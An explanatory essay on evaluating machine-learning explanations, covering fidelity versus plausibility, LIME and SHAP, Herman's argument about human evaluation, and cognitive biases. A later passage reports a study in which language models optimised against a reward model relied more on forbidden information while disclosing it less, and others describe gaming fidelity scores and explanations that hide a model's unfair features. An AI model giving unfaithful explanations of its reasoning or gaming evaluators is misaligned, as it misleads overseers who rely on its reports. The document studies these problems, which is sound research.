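# Judging machine learning explanations with human studies, and the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability

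## What explanations of a model are, and two tradeoffs that are easily confused

A machine learning model is a prediction rule that a computer has fitted to past cases. Banks use these models to decide who gets a loan, and courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again. Many are too large for anyone to read. Interpretability researchers try to make models understandable, either by building ones that people can read or by explaining ones that they can't. They often test explanations on people, because only people can tell whether they have understood something. But a person can find an explanation clear and convincing even when it doesn't match the model at all.

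*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares models that predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The data are about 10,000 real applications for credit secured on a home, which the credit-scoring company FICO released. Each application has 23 features, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts and the share of them never paid late. About half of the borrowers fell that far behind, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The models were right for roughly 67% to 74% of applicants kept out of the training data. A bank could use such a model to estimate an applicant's probability of default from the 23 features and refuse anyone above a cutoff.

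### Models people can read, and explanations for the rest

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black-box model as one whose workings are too complex for people to follow or are kept secret. So the bank's model is a black box to applicants if the bank keeps it secret, even if it is only a short formula.

An interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that people can read it directly. A small decision tree, for example, is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant has paid late in the past year and, if so, whether the oldest account is less than four years old. Each path through the questions ends in a prediction. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A generalized additive model also adds up one contribution per feature, but each contribution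 can follow a curve or change in steps, so a fifth late payment can matter less than the first. A risk score reduces the model to a table of points. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that doctors and courts use such scores partly because people can memorize them.

Chen and colleagues built an additive model for the FICO data, and its scoring of one feature, an external risk rating where lower is worse, shows what "readable" means in practice. An applicant rated 33 gets 0.782 points for being below 64, 0.748 for below 71, 0.595 for below 76 and 0.768 for below 81. The model subtracts 1.094 points for everyone with a rating, so the total is 1.799 points towards default. Anyone with the table can redo the sum or notice that a threshold looks wrong.

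If the bank prefers to keep its black box, it can produce a post-hoc explanation, a simpler account of what the trained model does. One common form is a surrogate model. To build one, the bank runs thousands of applications through the black box, records the decisions, and trains a small tree to reproduce them. The tree is a *global* explanation because it covers all applicants. A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as why this applicant was refused.

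*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a surrogate around a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the application and gets the black box's output for each. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. They form a feature attribution, meaning a score for each feature's share in the prediction.

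SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, produces feature attributions that add up exactly to the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant. For a linear model with independent features the formula is short:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \text{average of } x_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is the applicant's value. Suppose each late payment adds 0.5 to the risk score. If the average applicant has one late payment and this applicant has four, late payments get an attribution of 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5. When features interact, the effect of revealing one depends on which others have already been revealed, so SHAP averages that effect over every order of revealing them.

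Local explanations can each be reasonable and still confuse the reader when taken together. Chen and colleagues give the example of two messages that the same person might get from a credit agency. One praises low credit use ("The lower the better"), and the other warns that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. The person can't tell from these messages whether to borrow more or less, but could work it out from the scoring formula.

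### Three ways to test an explanation

Suppose the bank has a surrogate tree and a SHAP display and wants to know which is better. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by how much they involve people.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. The bank's loan officers would review applications with one explanation or the other, and the bank would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. This gives direct evidence of whether an explanation helps, but it is expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by a human colleague are an important baseline.

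*Human-grounded* evaluation uses simplified tasks, which lay people can usually do. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or name a change that would turn a refusal into an approval. They might also do forward simulation, where they see an application with its explanation and predict whether the model will refuse it. The right answer is the model's output, even where the model is wrong about the applicant.

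*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a computed score, such as the number of leaves on a decision tree, as a proxy for quality, so it needs no participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once a study with people has shown that the kind of model or the score is associated with understanding.

Most explanation methods are published without being tested with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI but could confirm a human test in only 128, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because their search only caught tests that the title or abstract mentioned in certain phrases. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which included real users. Suh and colleagues complain that many of the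 tests they found asked little more than whether participants thought the method explainable.

### Fidelity and plausibility

A participant who calls an explanation good could mean that it is convincing or that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness, which is also known as fidelity.

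An explanation of the loan model can be plausible without having fidelity, and vice versa. Say the black box refused an applicant mainly because of her postcode, but the lender tells her the reason was high debt. She has some debt, so she believes it. The explanation is plausible but has no fidelity. US law tries to prevent this. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the requirement that a lender's stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement still stands. One of its purposes is to discourage discrimination, which it can't do if a lender can give an innocuous reason in place of the real one.

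Conversely, an accurate explanation can seem absurd. Chen and colleagues point out that a model without the right constraints can rate an applicant as riskier *because* her credit history is longer. An accurate notice would then tell her that she was refused for having held accounts too long. Both she and the loan officer would find this absurd, but it would be more useful than a plausible, inaccurate notice because it would expose a fault that the bank should fix.

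Plausibility takes a person to measure. For a surrogate, a computer can calculate fidelity by comparing outputs, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of computed scores, lists 34 papers that do so in some form. With yes/no decisions, the usual measure is the share of cases on which surrogate and model agree, the definition in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024). With probabilities, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, averages the squared difference:

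$$D(g,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(g(X) - f(X))^2\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the surrogate, and $X$ is an input drawn from a population the evaluator chooses. A lower $D$ means higher fidelity.

That choice of population matters a lot. On an artificial problem with two features, Burger fitted surrogates around 50 borderline cases. The average squared difference between surrogate and model was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of a case but 0.109 close to the case, where a refused applicant would want the explanation to hold.

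A surrogate can also match a model's outputs without using the same features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so an approximation can use race even if COMPAS doesn't. Similarly, a surrogate for the loan model could match its decisions by using postcode when the model itself uses income.

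The meaning of a feature attribution can also be unclear. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score only in combination, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method related to SHAP gives credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice limited to two "main reasons" lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either listed item. The notice is faithful if "main reasons" means the largest shares of the total, but not if it means the items whose correction would lower the score most. Fidelity can therefore be measured only after someone has decided what the explanation is supposed to mean.

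Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge an explanation's fidelity to the model. People who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation, and when people are asked to rate fidelity anyway, they rate plausibility instead.

### Two tradeoffs

"Accuracy" can mean how well a model's predictions match real outcomes, or how well an explanation matches the model. Each kind of accuracy has its own tradeoff with interpretability.

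The accuracy-interpretability tradeoff is the claim that a more interpretable model must predict real outcomes less well. It concerns which model the bank should use. Rudin and colleagues write the training of an interpretable model roughly like this:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

The $y_i$ are outcomes: whether applicant $i$ really defaulted. The constant $C$ sets how much the designer cares about readability.

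The fidelity-simplicity tradeoff is the loss of fidelity when someone makes the explanation of a fixed model simpler. The bank has already chosen its model, and the only question is how to describe it. LIME solves this problem:

$$\min_g \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \;+\; \Omega(g)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the explanation $g$ mimics the model $f$ near applicant $x$, where $\pi_x$ defines "near", and $\Omega$ measures the complexity of $g$. The two formulas have the same form, but this one does not contain $y$, so it does not take into account whether applicants repaid their loans.

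A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. The bank's black box makes a yes/no prediction for each of 1,000 past applicants and gets 740 right. A surrogate tree with eight leaves makes the same prediction as the black box for 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Black box right** | 690 | 50 |
| **Black box wrong** | 50 | 210 |

The black box and the tree agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 690 + 210 = 900 of the 1,000 cases, so fidelity is 90%. Each is right 690 + 50 = 740 times, so simplifying lowered fidelity by ten points without reducing predictive accuracy.

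Whether the tree is good enough depends on whether it is used to explain the black box or to replace it. As an explanation, it is seriously flawed because it gives the opposite of the model's actual decision for 100 applicants, and Rudin argues that nobody can trust explanations that are wrong a tenth of the time. If the tree replaced the black box, it would not have this flaw, because its rules would be the real reasons for each decision. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) makes the same distinction, using fidelity to evaluate rules meant to explain a black box and mainly accuracy on new cases to evaluate rules meant to replace it.

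The tie at 740 was my choice of numbers, so to speak, and 90% agreement doesn't guarantee it.

The same 90% agreement is possible with a tree that is right for anywhere from 640 to 840 applicants, depending on how often the tree is right in the 100 cases where it disagrees with the model. For yes/no predictions, a model and its surrogate can differ in accuracy by as much as the share of cases on which they disagree.

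On real data, a surrogate can be less accurate or more accurate than the model it imitates. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's $R^2$ (the share of variation it accounts for, where 1 is perfect) was 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 on those costs. An ordinary linear model trained directly on them scored 0.78, so the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs less accurately than an equally simple model. On California house prices, another surrogate had larger errors than its network across the middle of the income range and smaller errors in the richest tenth, although its fidelity was nearly the same in both. These are small networks on two datasets, so the sizes of the gaps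 don't generalize, but the results show that accuracy can't be inferred from a fidelity score.

The two tradeoffs also differ in how certain they are. For a fixed model, some loss of fidelity is close to unavoidable. A tree with eight leaves can copy anything that a tree with four can, and Rudin observes that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be the model itself. Whether readable models must predict outcomes less well is an empirical question, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute it.

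The two tradeoffs are easily confused because both involve simplification. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) notes that an interpretable model is a simplified account of the world, while a post-hoc explanation is a simplified account of a model. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, use separate names for how well an explanation carries over to new cases, how faithful it is and how well it persuades, but many authors use "accuracy" for more than one of these. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warns that designers who rely on human judgements may lose control of the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability, where "accuracy" mostly means fidelity.

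This raises two questions. How can researchers use people to judge explanations without letting those people's biases shape the explanations? And does making a model more interpretable reduce its predictive accuracy, or does it only appear to because of how researchers measure interpretability and accuracy?

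## How evaluation by people can change what explanations say

Herman's 2017 position paper describes a research field that grades its explanations by asking people. Researchers build explanation methods, test them on participants, publish the ones that do well and copy what others have published. Herman argues that this routine can favour explanations that match what people already believe over explanations that match the model, even if nobody wants that. The paper has no data, so the argument depends on whether later work supports each step.

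### Herman's argument

Herman distinguishes three things that could each be called "the explanation". An *explanation vehicle* is the type of model that serves as the explanation, such as a decision tree, sometimes with a size limit. An *explanation strategy* is the vehicle plus everything else needed to generate an explanation, including the objective function (the quantity that fitting minimizes), constraints and settings. An *explanation system* is a strategy after someone has fitted it to a particular model. In the lending example, "small trees" would be a vehicle, and "find the small tree whose outputs are closest to the model's" would be the core of a strategy. Once the bank has fitted a tree to its own black box, it has a system.

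A strategy is descriptive if it produces the highest fidelity the vehicle allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that fidelity to suit the reader. Herman doesn't treat persuasion as wrong in itself, and her most common example is simplification, which nearly everyone accepts.

Whether an explanation is descriptive or persuasive depends on how someone defines the vehicle. The best decision tree with at most eight leaves is persuasive if the vehicle is "decision trees", because a bigger tree would have had higher fidelity, but descriptive if the vehicle is "decision trees with at most eight leaves". Herman's definitions allow both readings, so a team can truthfully report the best fidelity its vehicle allows without mentioning how much it lost by choosing that vehicle.

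Human evaluation can change what explanations say because evaluators often don't measure what designers optimize. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, designed LIME to keep explanations simple, using simplicity as a proxy for interpretability. But studies that compare explanation methods often measure whether people trust or understand the explanations, which depends on much more than simplicity, including whether an explanation matches what the participant expected. Herman thinks that when those expectations are wrong, there is a point beyond which bringing an explanation closer to the reader's mistaken belief can improve its ratings, even as it becomes less faithful or more complicated.

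Some expectations differ between readers, but others may be common to all people. Herman uses the term "implicit human cognitive bias" for shared human characteristics that affect how well an explanation performs. Such a bias enters when people grade explanations, even if no designer writes it into the objective function.

Publication then amplifies the effect, because venues tend to publish the methods with the best results and other researchers build on those. Herman compares this to overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data. Here the methods would be fitted to the quirks of the people who grade them, which she adds would be hard to detect afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed pooling the results of many evaluations to find out which factors make explanations work, but if the published methods are already a skewed sample, the pooled results will be skewed too.

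To illustrate the selection with invented numbers, suppose participants' ratings equal 0.3 × fidelity + 0.7 × agreement with their own beliefs.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Agreement with the reader's beliefs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.565 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.840 |
| C (a variant of B) | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.859 |

B beats A, so the next team tries variations on B and publishes C. Ratings have now gone up twice, which looks like steady progress to anyone who checks only the ratings, but fidelity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.60. A would beat B only if fidelity had more than two thirds of the weight, and even a weight of 0.3 may be too high, since participants usually can't see the model.

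In the example, A is better on fidelity and B on agreement. If the explanations that people agreed with were also the more faithful ones, choosing by ratings would improve both fidelity and agreement. The argument therefore depends on how often researchers reward agreement, and on whether agreement and fidelity favor different explanations in practice.

### How often researchers reward plausibility

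Evaluations often reward plausibility. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many authors blur the distinction between plausibility and fidelity, which they credit to Herman, and they listed the SHAP paper as one example. In their 2022 survey, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta and colleagues report that researchers commonly evaluate a new method by showing a few examples, possibly hand-picked, that look reasonable.

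Formal scores have the same tendency. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023; XAI means explainable AI) draws on that survey's data. Of 181 papers that proposed a method and tested it quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the twelve criteria. Researchers usually measure plausibility by having people mark the features that *they* think matter, then computing how much the method's output overlaps with those marks. Human expectations can thus influence a method even when no participant sees its output. The paper also cites a study of 25 machine learning practitioners, 32% of whom chose an explanation method by its plausibility.

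Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how people would rate explanations, partly so that designers could use it to build new methods. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, they had 24 people rate explanations that 20 methods produced for image classifiers. The first question was whether the explanation was consistent with how the rater would have explained the image. Kazmierczak and colleagues intend the model to be used alongside fidelity scores, but a designer who used it alone could go through many rounds of Herman's loop in an afternoon, without waiting for new papers between rounds.

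Recent studies still use questions that can't detect a loss of fidelity. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) selects features partly for how understandable they are, turns their SHAP scores into sentences, and asks participants which of two explanations they understood better.

### Does tuning for plausibility cost fidelity?

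*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* tests the selection step most directly. It compares 16 post-hoc methods on models that grade brain tumours from MRI scans. Each method produces a heatmap of the regions that mattered to the prediction. A heatmap is more plausible when more of it falls inside the tumour outline that people marked. The paper counts an explanation as misleading if it is highly plausible but the model's prediction is wrong. Methods with higher average plausibility had a larger share of misleading explanations, so a hospital that picked the most plausible method would tend to get more misleading explanations.

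This result supports Herman less strongly than it appears to. A misleading explanation in this sense can have perfect fidelity, since a model can base its grade on the tumour and still get it wrong. Some of the correlation is also to be expected, because a method that highlights the tumour more often overall will usually do so more often when the model is wrong. The 16 methods also differed in fidelity, which may account for some of the correlation. The same tendency appeared among the five methods with the highest fidelity, but five are too few for a statistical test.

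The paper shows why plausible explanations of wrong predictions are worrying. In an earlier study by the same team, 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 scans, first alone and then with the model's prediction and heatmap. They also rated how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it didn't. Some of the surgeons who agreed had probably reached the same answer on their own, but plausible explanations still increased agreement in an analysis that adjusted for how easy each scan was.

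Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested what happens when developers train directly for plausibility. They trained classifiers to recognize clothing in pictures that contained a planted shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually indicated the correct answer, so a model could do well while ignoring the clothes. One group of training methods pushed the model's explanations to highlight the garment. On average, these methods raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on pictures where the shortcut no longer worked. A different method, which also trained the model on pictures showing only the garment, improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Higher plausibility didn't reliably come with higher fidelity, as one would expect if some models had learned to highlight the garment in their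 explanations while still using the shortcut.

Dembinsky and colleagues found that fidelity did not follow plausibility, which is a weaker result than finding that fidelity fell. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, come closer to showing a fall. They studied language models that explain their answers step by step, together with a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. In one task, the language model had to fill in a pronoun in a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was told not to rely on gender stereotypes. The researchers generated up to 16 responses per sentence and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Compared with taking a single response, this raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The share of explanations that acknowledged the profession's influence rose less than half as much, from 23.3% to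 30.3%.

In another task, the prompt included an algebra problem and its solution, with an instruction not to use the solution. Keeping only the response that the reward model scored highest raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that disclosed using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some of that gain must have come from correct answers that the language model worked out for itself, since the reward model favours those too. A cleaner comparison comes from training on the reward model's preferences, which in seven of eight cases increased the language model's reliance on the forbidden information by more than it increased disclosure.

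Ferreira and colleagues designed these tasks to create a conflict between a good answer and an honest explanation, and their language models were small. But the cause they identify is general. The reward model has no access to the process that produced a response, only to the response itself, and the same is true of a person who rates explanations.

Preference can also be a poor guide to usefulness. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell human writing from AI writing using short hints from a language model. With ordinary hints, people were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. With hints from a model trained to help people decide correctly, they were right 63.8% of the time, more than eight points higher than with hints from a model trained on human preferences. However, the study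 measured people's decisions, not the hints' fidelity to the model, and the hints are more about the text than about the model.

Some evidence points the other way. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) trained explanations to be useful for predicting what a customer will like. Between 58% and 64% of respondents preferred these explanations, and their fidelity matched or exceeded that of the alternatives. The paper suggests that explanations do better both with people and on fidelity when they capture what drives customers' choices. In terms of the toy example, agreement and fidelity rise together when the model has learned the same patterns people know. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. It found that language models' explanations of their own answers do help. Most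 such models have gone through preference training, so that training evidently leaves some information about the model in its explanations.

There is good evidence that explanations can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. There is less evidence on whether fidelity falls, and most of it comes from studies of direct optimization. The slower process Herman describes, through publication and imitation, is harder to test because that would require tracking the fidelity of published methods over years.

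### Scores that wear out

HotpotQA is a public leaderboard for systems that answer a question and pick out the Wikipedia sentences that support the answer. It ranks systems by an automatic score, which compares both the answer and the sentences with ones that people have marked as correct. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) had 75 crowdworkers rate ten of the submitted systems and five artificial ones. They then correlated the automatic score with the human ratings for the real systems submitted within a 12-month window, and repeated this as they moved the window forward. The correlation was moderate at first, then declined, and became negative for some ratings.

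Schuff and colleagues read this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The sample is small, with ten systems and five raters for each, and if the later systems had similar scores, that alone would have lowered the correlation. The leaderboard teams optimized for an automatic score and moved away from what people valued, whereas Herman worries that teams will optimize for human ratings and produce explanations that are less faithful to the model. The study shows that a measure of explanation quality can lose its value within a few years as a field optimizes for it, which supports her argument only by analogy.

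It would be tempting to drop human ratings and compute fidelity instead, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that people can game fidelity scores too. They looked at methods that explain a prediction about a text by highlighting words. One common score, *comprehensiveness*, is the drop in the model's confidence when someone deletes the highlighted words:

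$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y}\mid x) - f(\hat{y}\mid x \setminus e)$$

Here $x$ is the full text, $e$ is the highlighted words and $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction. If the model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed, the score is 0.3.

Hsia and colleagues wrapped the model in a program that detects whether words are missing. If none are, the program returns the model's usual output. If the highlighted words are missing, it reports zero confidence in the original prediction, so the score in this example becomes 0.7. On real film reviews, the wrapper raised one method's score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than any of the three real methods scored without it.

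An honest team wouldn't build such a wrapper, but researchers who pick models and methods by this score could still end up favouring ones that merely react strongly to damaged text. Computed scores do have one advantage over ratings, because calculating them requires running the model.

### Is it a fault to fit the reader?

Many researchers think that an explanation *should* fit its reader. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be plausible before anyone can understand it, because plausibility is part of how people make sense of things. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations that clash with people's mental models may put people off a system that would have helped them. In interviews for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), one participant called technical transparency "irrelevant when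 users don't understand the concepts behind it anyway". On this view, explanation A in the toy example should lose, because people have to accept an explanation before it can explain anything to them.

Herman accepts this reasoning for some other fields. People also judge machine translation, and their habits surely influence which systems are rated best. But a translation system succeeds by doing what human translators do, so moving closer to human habits is mostly progress. An explanation has to suit the reader and also match the model, and the reader usually can't check whether it matches.

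Separating the form of an explanation from its content resolves part of the disagreement. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives the example of a classifier that labels a photo "bee" while the heatmap highlights flowers. The heatmap alone is confusing, but a caption saying that the highlighted features are flowers makes it clear that the model recognizes bees by the flowers around them. No person would give that reason, so the explanation is implausible, but it is easy to understand and it exposes a fault. Changing the content to make it more plausible, instead of clarifying the form, would have hidden that fault.

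Much of what the defenders want is a change in how explanations are presented. *PONTE* (2026) adjusts the style of written explanations to each reader's preferences, which needn't affect fidelity as long as the facts stay the same. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* recommends giving up completeness rather than fidelity, and concedes that an explanation can be meaningful to its user without being faithful to the model. But an incomplete explanation can still be deceptive, as when a refusal notice omits the main reason.

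Explanations can improve people's decisions even when they are false. Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show this, in answer to the stronger defence that explanations exist to help people make decisions, so whatever improves decisions is good. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that look sensible, reject the ones that don't, and make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. That might be acceptable for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a prediction, but not for a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge's case worries Jacovi and Goldberg most.

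If explanations are equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong, a person using them can be less accurate than the model alone. Say a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and the explanations lead the doctor to accept a random 70% of the model's answers and rely on their own judgment for the rest. The doctor will then be right 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of the time.

The best reason to worry about fitting explanations to the reader is that nobody notices when it goes wrong. Readers will complain about an explanation they can't follow, and the designer can fix it, but they have no reason to complain about one that is clear, agreeable and false, and they may rate it highly. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites an experiment in which Lakkaraju and Bastani tested something close to this on 47 law students. Explanations that hid the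 unfair features of a model for bail decisions increased the students' trust in it.

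## Which biases affect people's judgements of explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, first asked the 47 law students which facts a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates, along with three explanations of it. Each explanation was a set of if-then rules that matched the model's predictions for 97% to 99% of defendants kept out of the training data.

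In the main test, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
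| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each row covers only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. The students assumed that the explanations used the same features as the model, even though they were warned in the instructions that the explanations showed only correlations. Their reasoning would have been sound if that assumption had been true.

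As with the approximation of COMPAS, a fidelity score wouldn't have exposed the mismatch in features. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can use different features from the model even at 100% fidelity. If two features always have equal values, a model that uses only the first and an explanation that uses only the second will agree on every case.

A designer who chose explanations by this kind of trust rating would learn to leave out features that readers object to and add ones they expect. Letting readers look through several explanations of the same model may help. Six more students could do this, and only one trusted the model, though six people can't establish much.

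### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. "If all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly" is a valid argument. People call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that belief bias distorts forward simulation. If a model is usually right, participants can predict its output by working out the right answer themselves, without using the explanation.

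To test this, they used two models that answer questions by picking words from a Wikipedia passage. One was right on about 75% of the questions. They trained the other to return the first appearance in the passage of the question's last word, and it was right on only about 15%. The explanations highlighted the ten words with the highest scores from one of two feature attribution methods. The *gradient* method measures how much a tiny change to each word would change the model's output. *Integrated gradients* adds up these effects along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

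González and colleagues had 123 crowdworkers predict the models' answers and showed them the model's actual answer after each guess. They treated each person's first 15 guesses as training and left them out of the analysis.

| Share of the model's answers that participants predicted | Accurate model | Last-word model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 16% |
| Gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

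Testing only the accurate model would have favored integrated gradients, but plain gradients did better by 11 points on the model that behaved unlike a person. Without an explanation, participants gave the *right* answer for the last-word model 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. They kept doing this even though they had repeatedly seen the model's real answers.

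The ranking of explanation methods also depended on the models in a second experiment, where 48 people saw highlighted words from two models and picked the better model. They chose correctly between the accurate model and the last-word model 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with gradients, which is not a significant difference. González and colleagues then replaced the last-word model with a mediocre one that made more human-like mistakes. With this pair, participants were right 85% of the time with gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing.

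Belief bias may not explain all of this. The last-word model follows a simple rule, and gradients may show that rule more clearly. In the harder comparison, about half of the comments on integrated gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. If the model did rely on those words, integrated gradients were the more faithful method and lost the comparison for that reason. González and colleagues leave that question open.

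Even so, testing only accurate models is risky. A method that always highlighted the right answer, whatever the model did, would let people predict the accurate model's output about 75% of the time, even though the highlights would contain no information about how that model works. For the last-word model, the same method would let people predict the output only about 15% of the time.

### Biases in reading rules

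Designers usually assume that people prefer shorter rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested this assumption on rules produced by machine learning programs. They collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 crowdworkers in five experiments. In a typical comparison, a worker saw a short rule and a long one and rated which was more plausible on a five-point scale. The rules covered traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers chose these topics because lay people could understand the rules but couldn't reliably tell whether they were true.

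There was no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and they showed a weak preference for longer ones in two of the four topics. The two rules in each pair they compared applied to a similar number of cases, so the longer one wasn't just narrower. This complicates Herman's argument, in which simplification is the most common way to fit an explanation to a reader. A designer who chose rules by how plausible people found them might end up adding conditions.

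People judge a rule by its content as well as its length. Fürnkranz and colleagues give examples from a 2012 study by Paulheim, in which a program searched for rules that predict a city's quality of life. People gave high ratings to the rule "host city of the Summer Olympics". They gave low ratings to a rule that required at least one music recording and at least 22 companies, although it also separated good cities from bad ones well. In these ratings, people favoured conditions that sound like reasons for a good quality of life over conditions that only predict it.

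For most other biases, the evidence comes from general psychology. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) discuss twenty that could affect how people read rules. They ran no experiments for the review, and they call for studies on machine learning itself. The table gives six of their predictions.

| Bias | Result in general psychology | What it would reward in a rule |
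|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy (judging two things together as likelier than one of them alone) | 85% thought a former student activist was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | Extra conditions that fit a familiar picture |
| Misreading "and" | About a quarter took "A and B" to include anything that was either A or B | Extra conditions, because each one seems to make the rule cover more cases |
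| Insensitivity to sample size | Only 22% saw that a small hospital has more days than a large one when over 60% of newborns are boys | A high success rate on very few cases |
| Recognition heuristic | When people knew only one of two cities, they usually guessed that it was the larger | Familiar features |
| Primacy effect | 48% would buy a product if they read its description before its price, and 22% if they read the price first | A place at the top of the list |
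| Weak evidence effect | Weak evidence of guilt made people *less* sure that a suspect was guilty | Fewer weak conditions |

The first two biases would make longer rules more attractive, while the last would make people prefer a rule with a single strong condition to one that also has a weak condition. Their combined effect on a real rule is therefore hard to predict without testing it.

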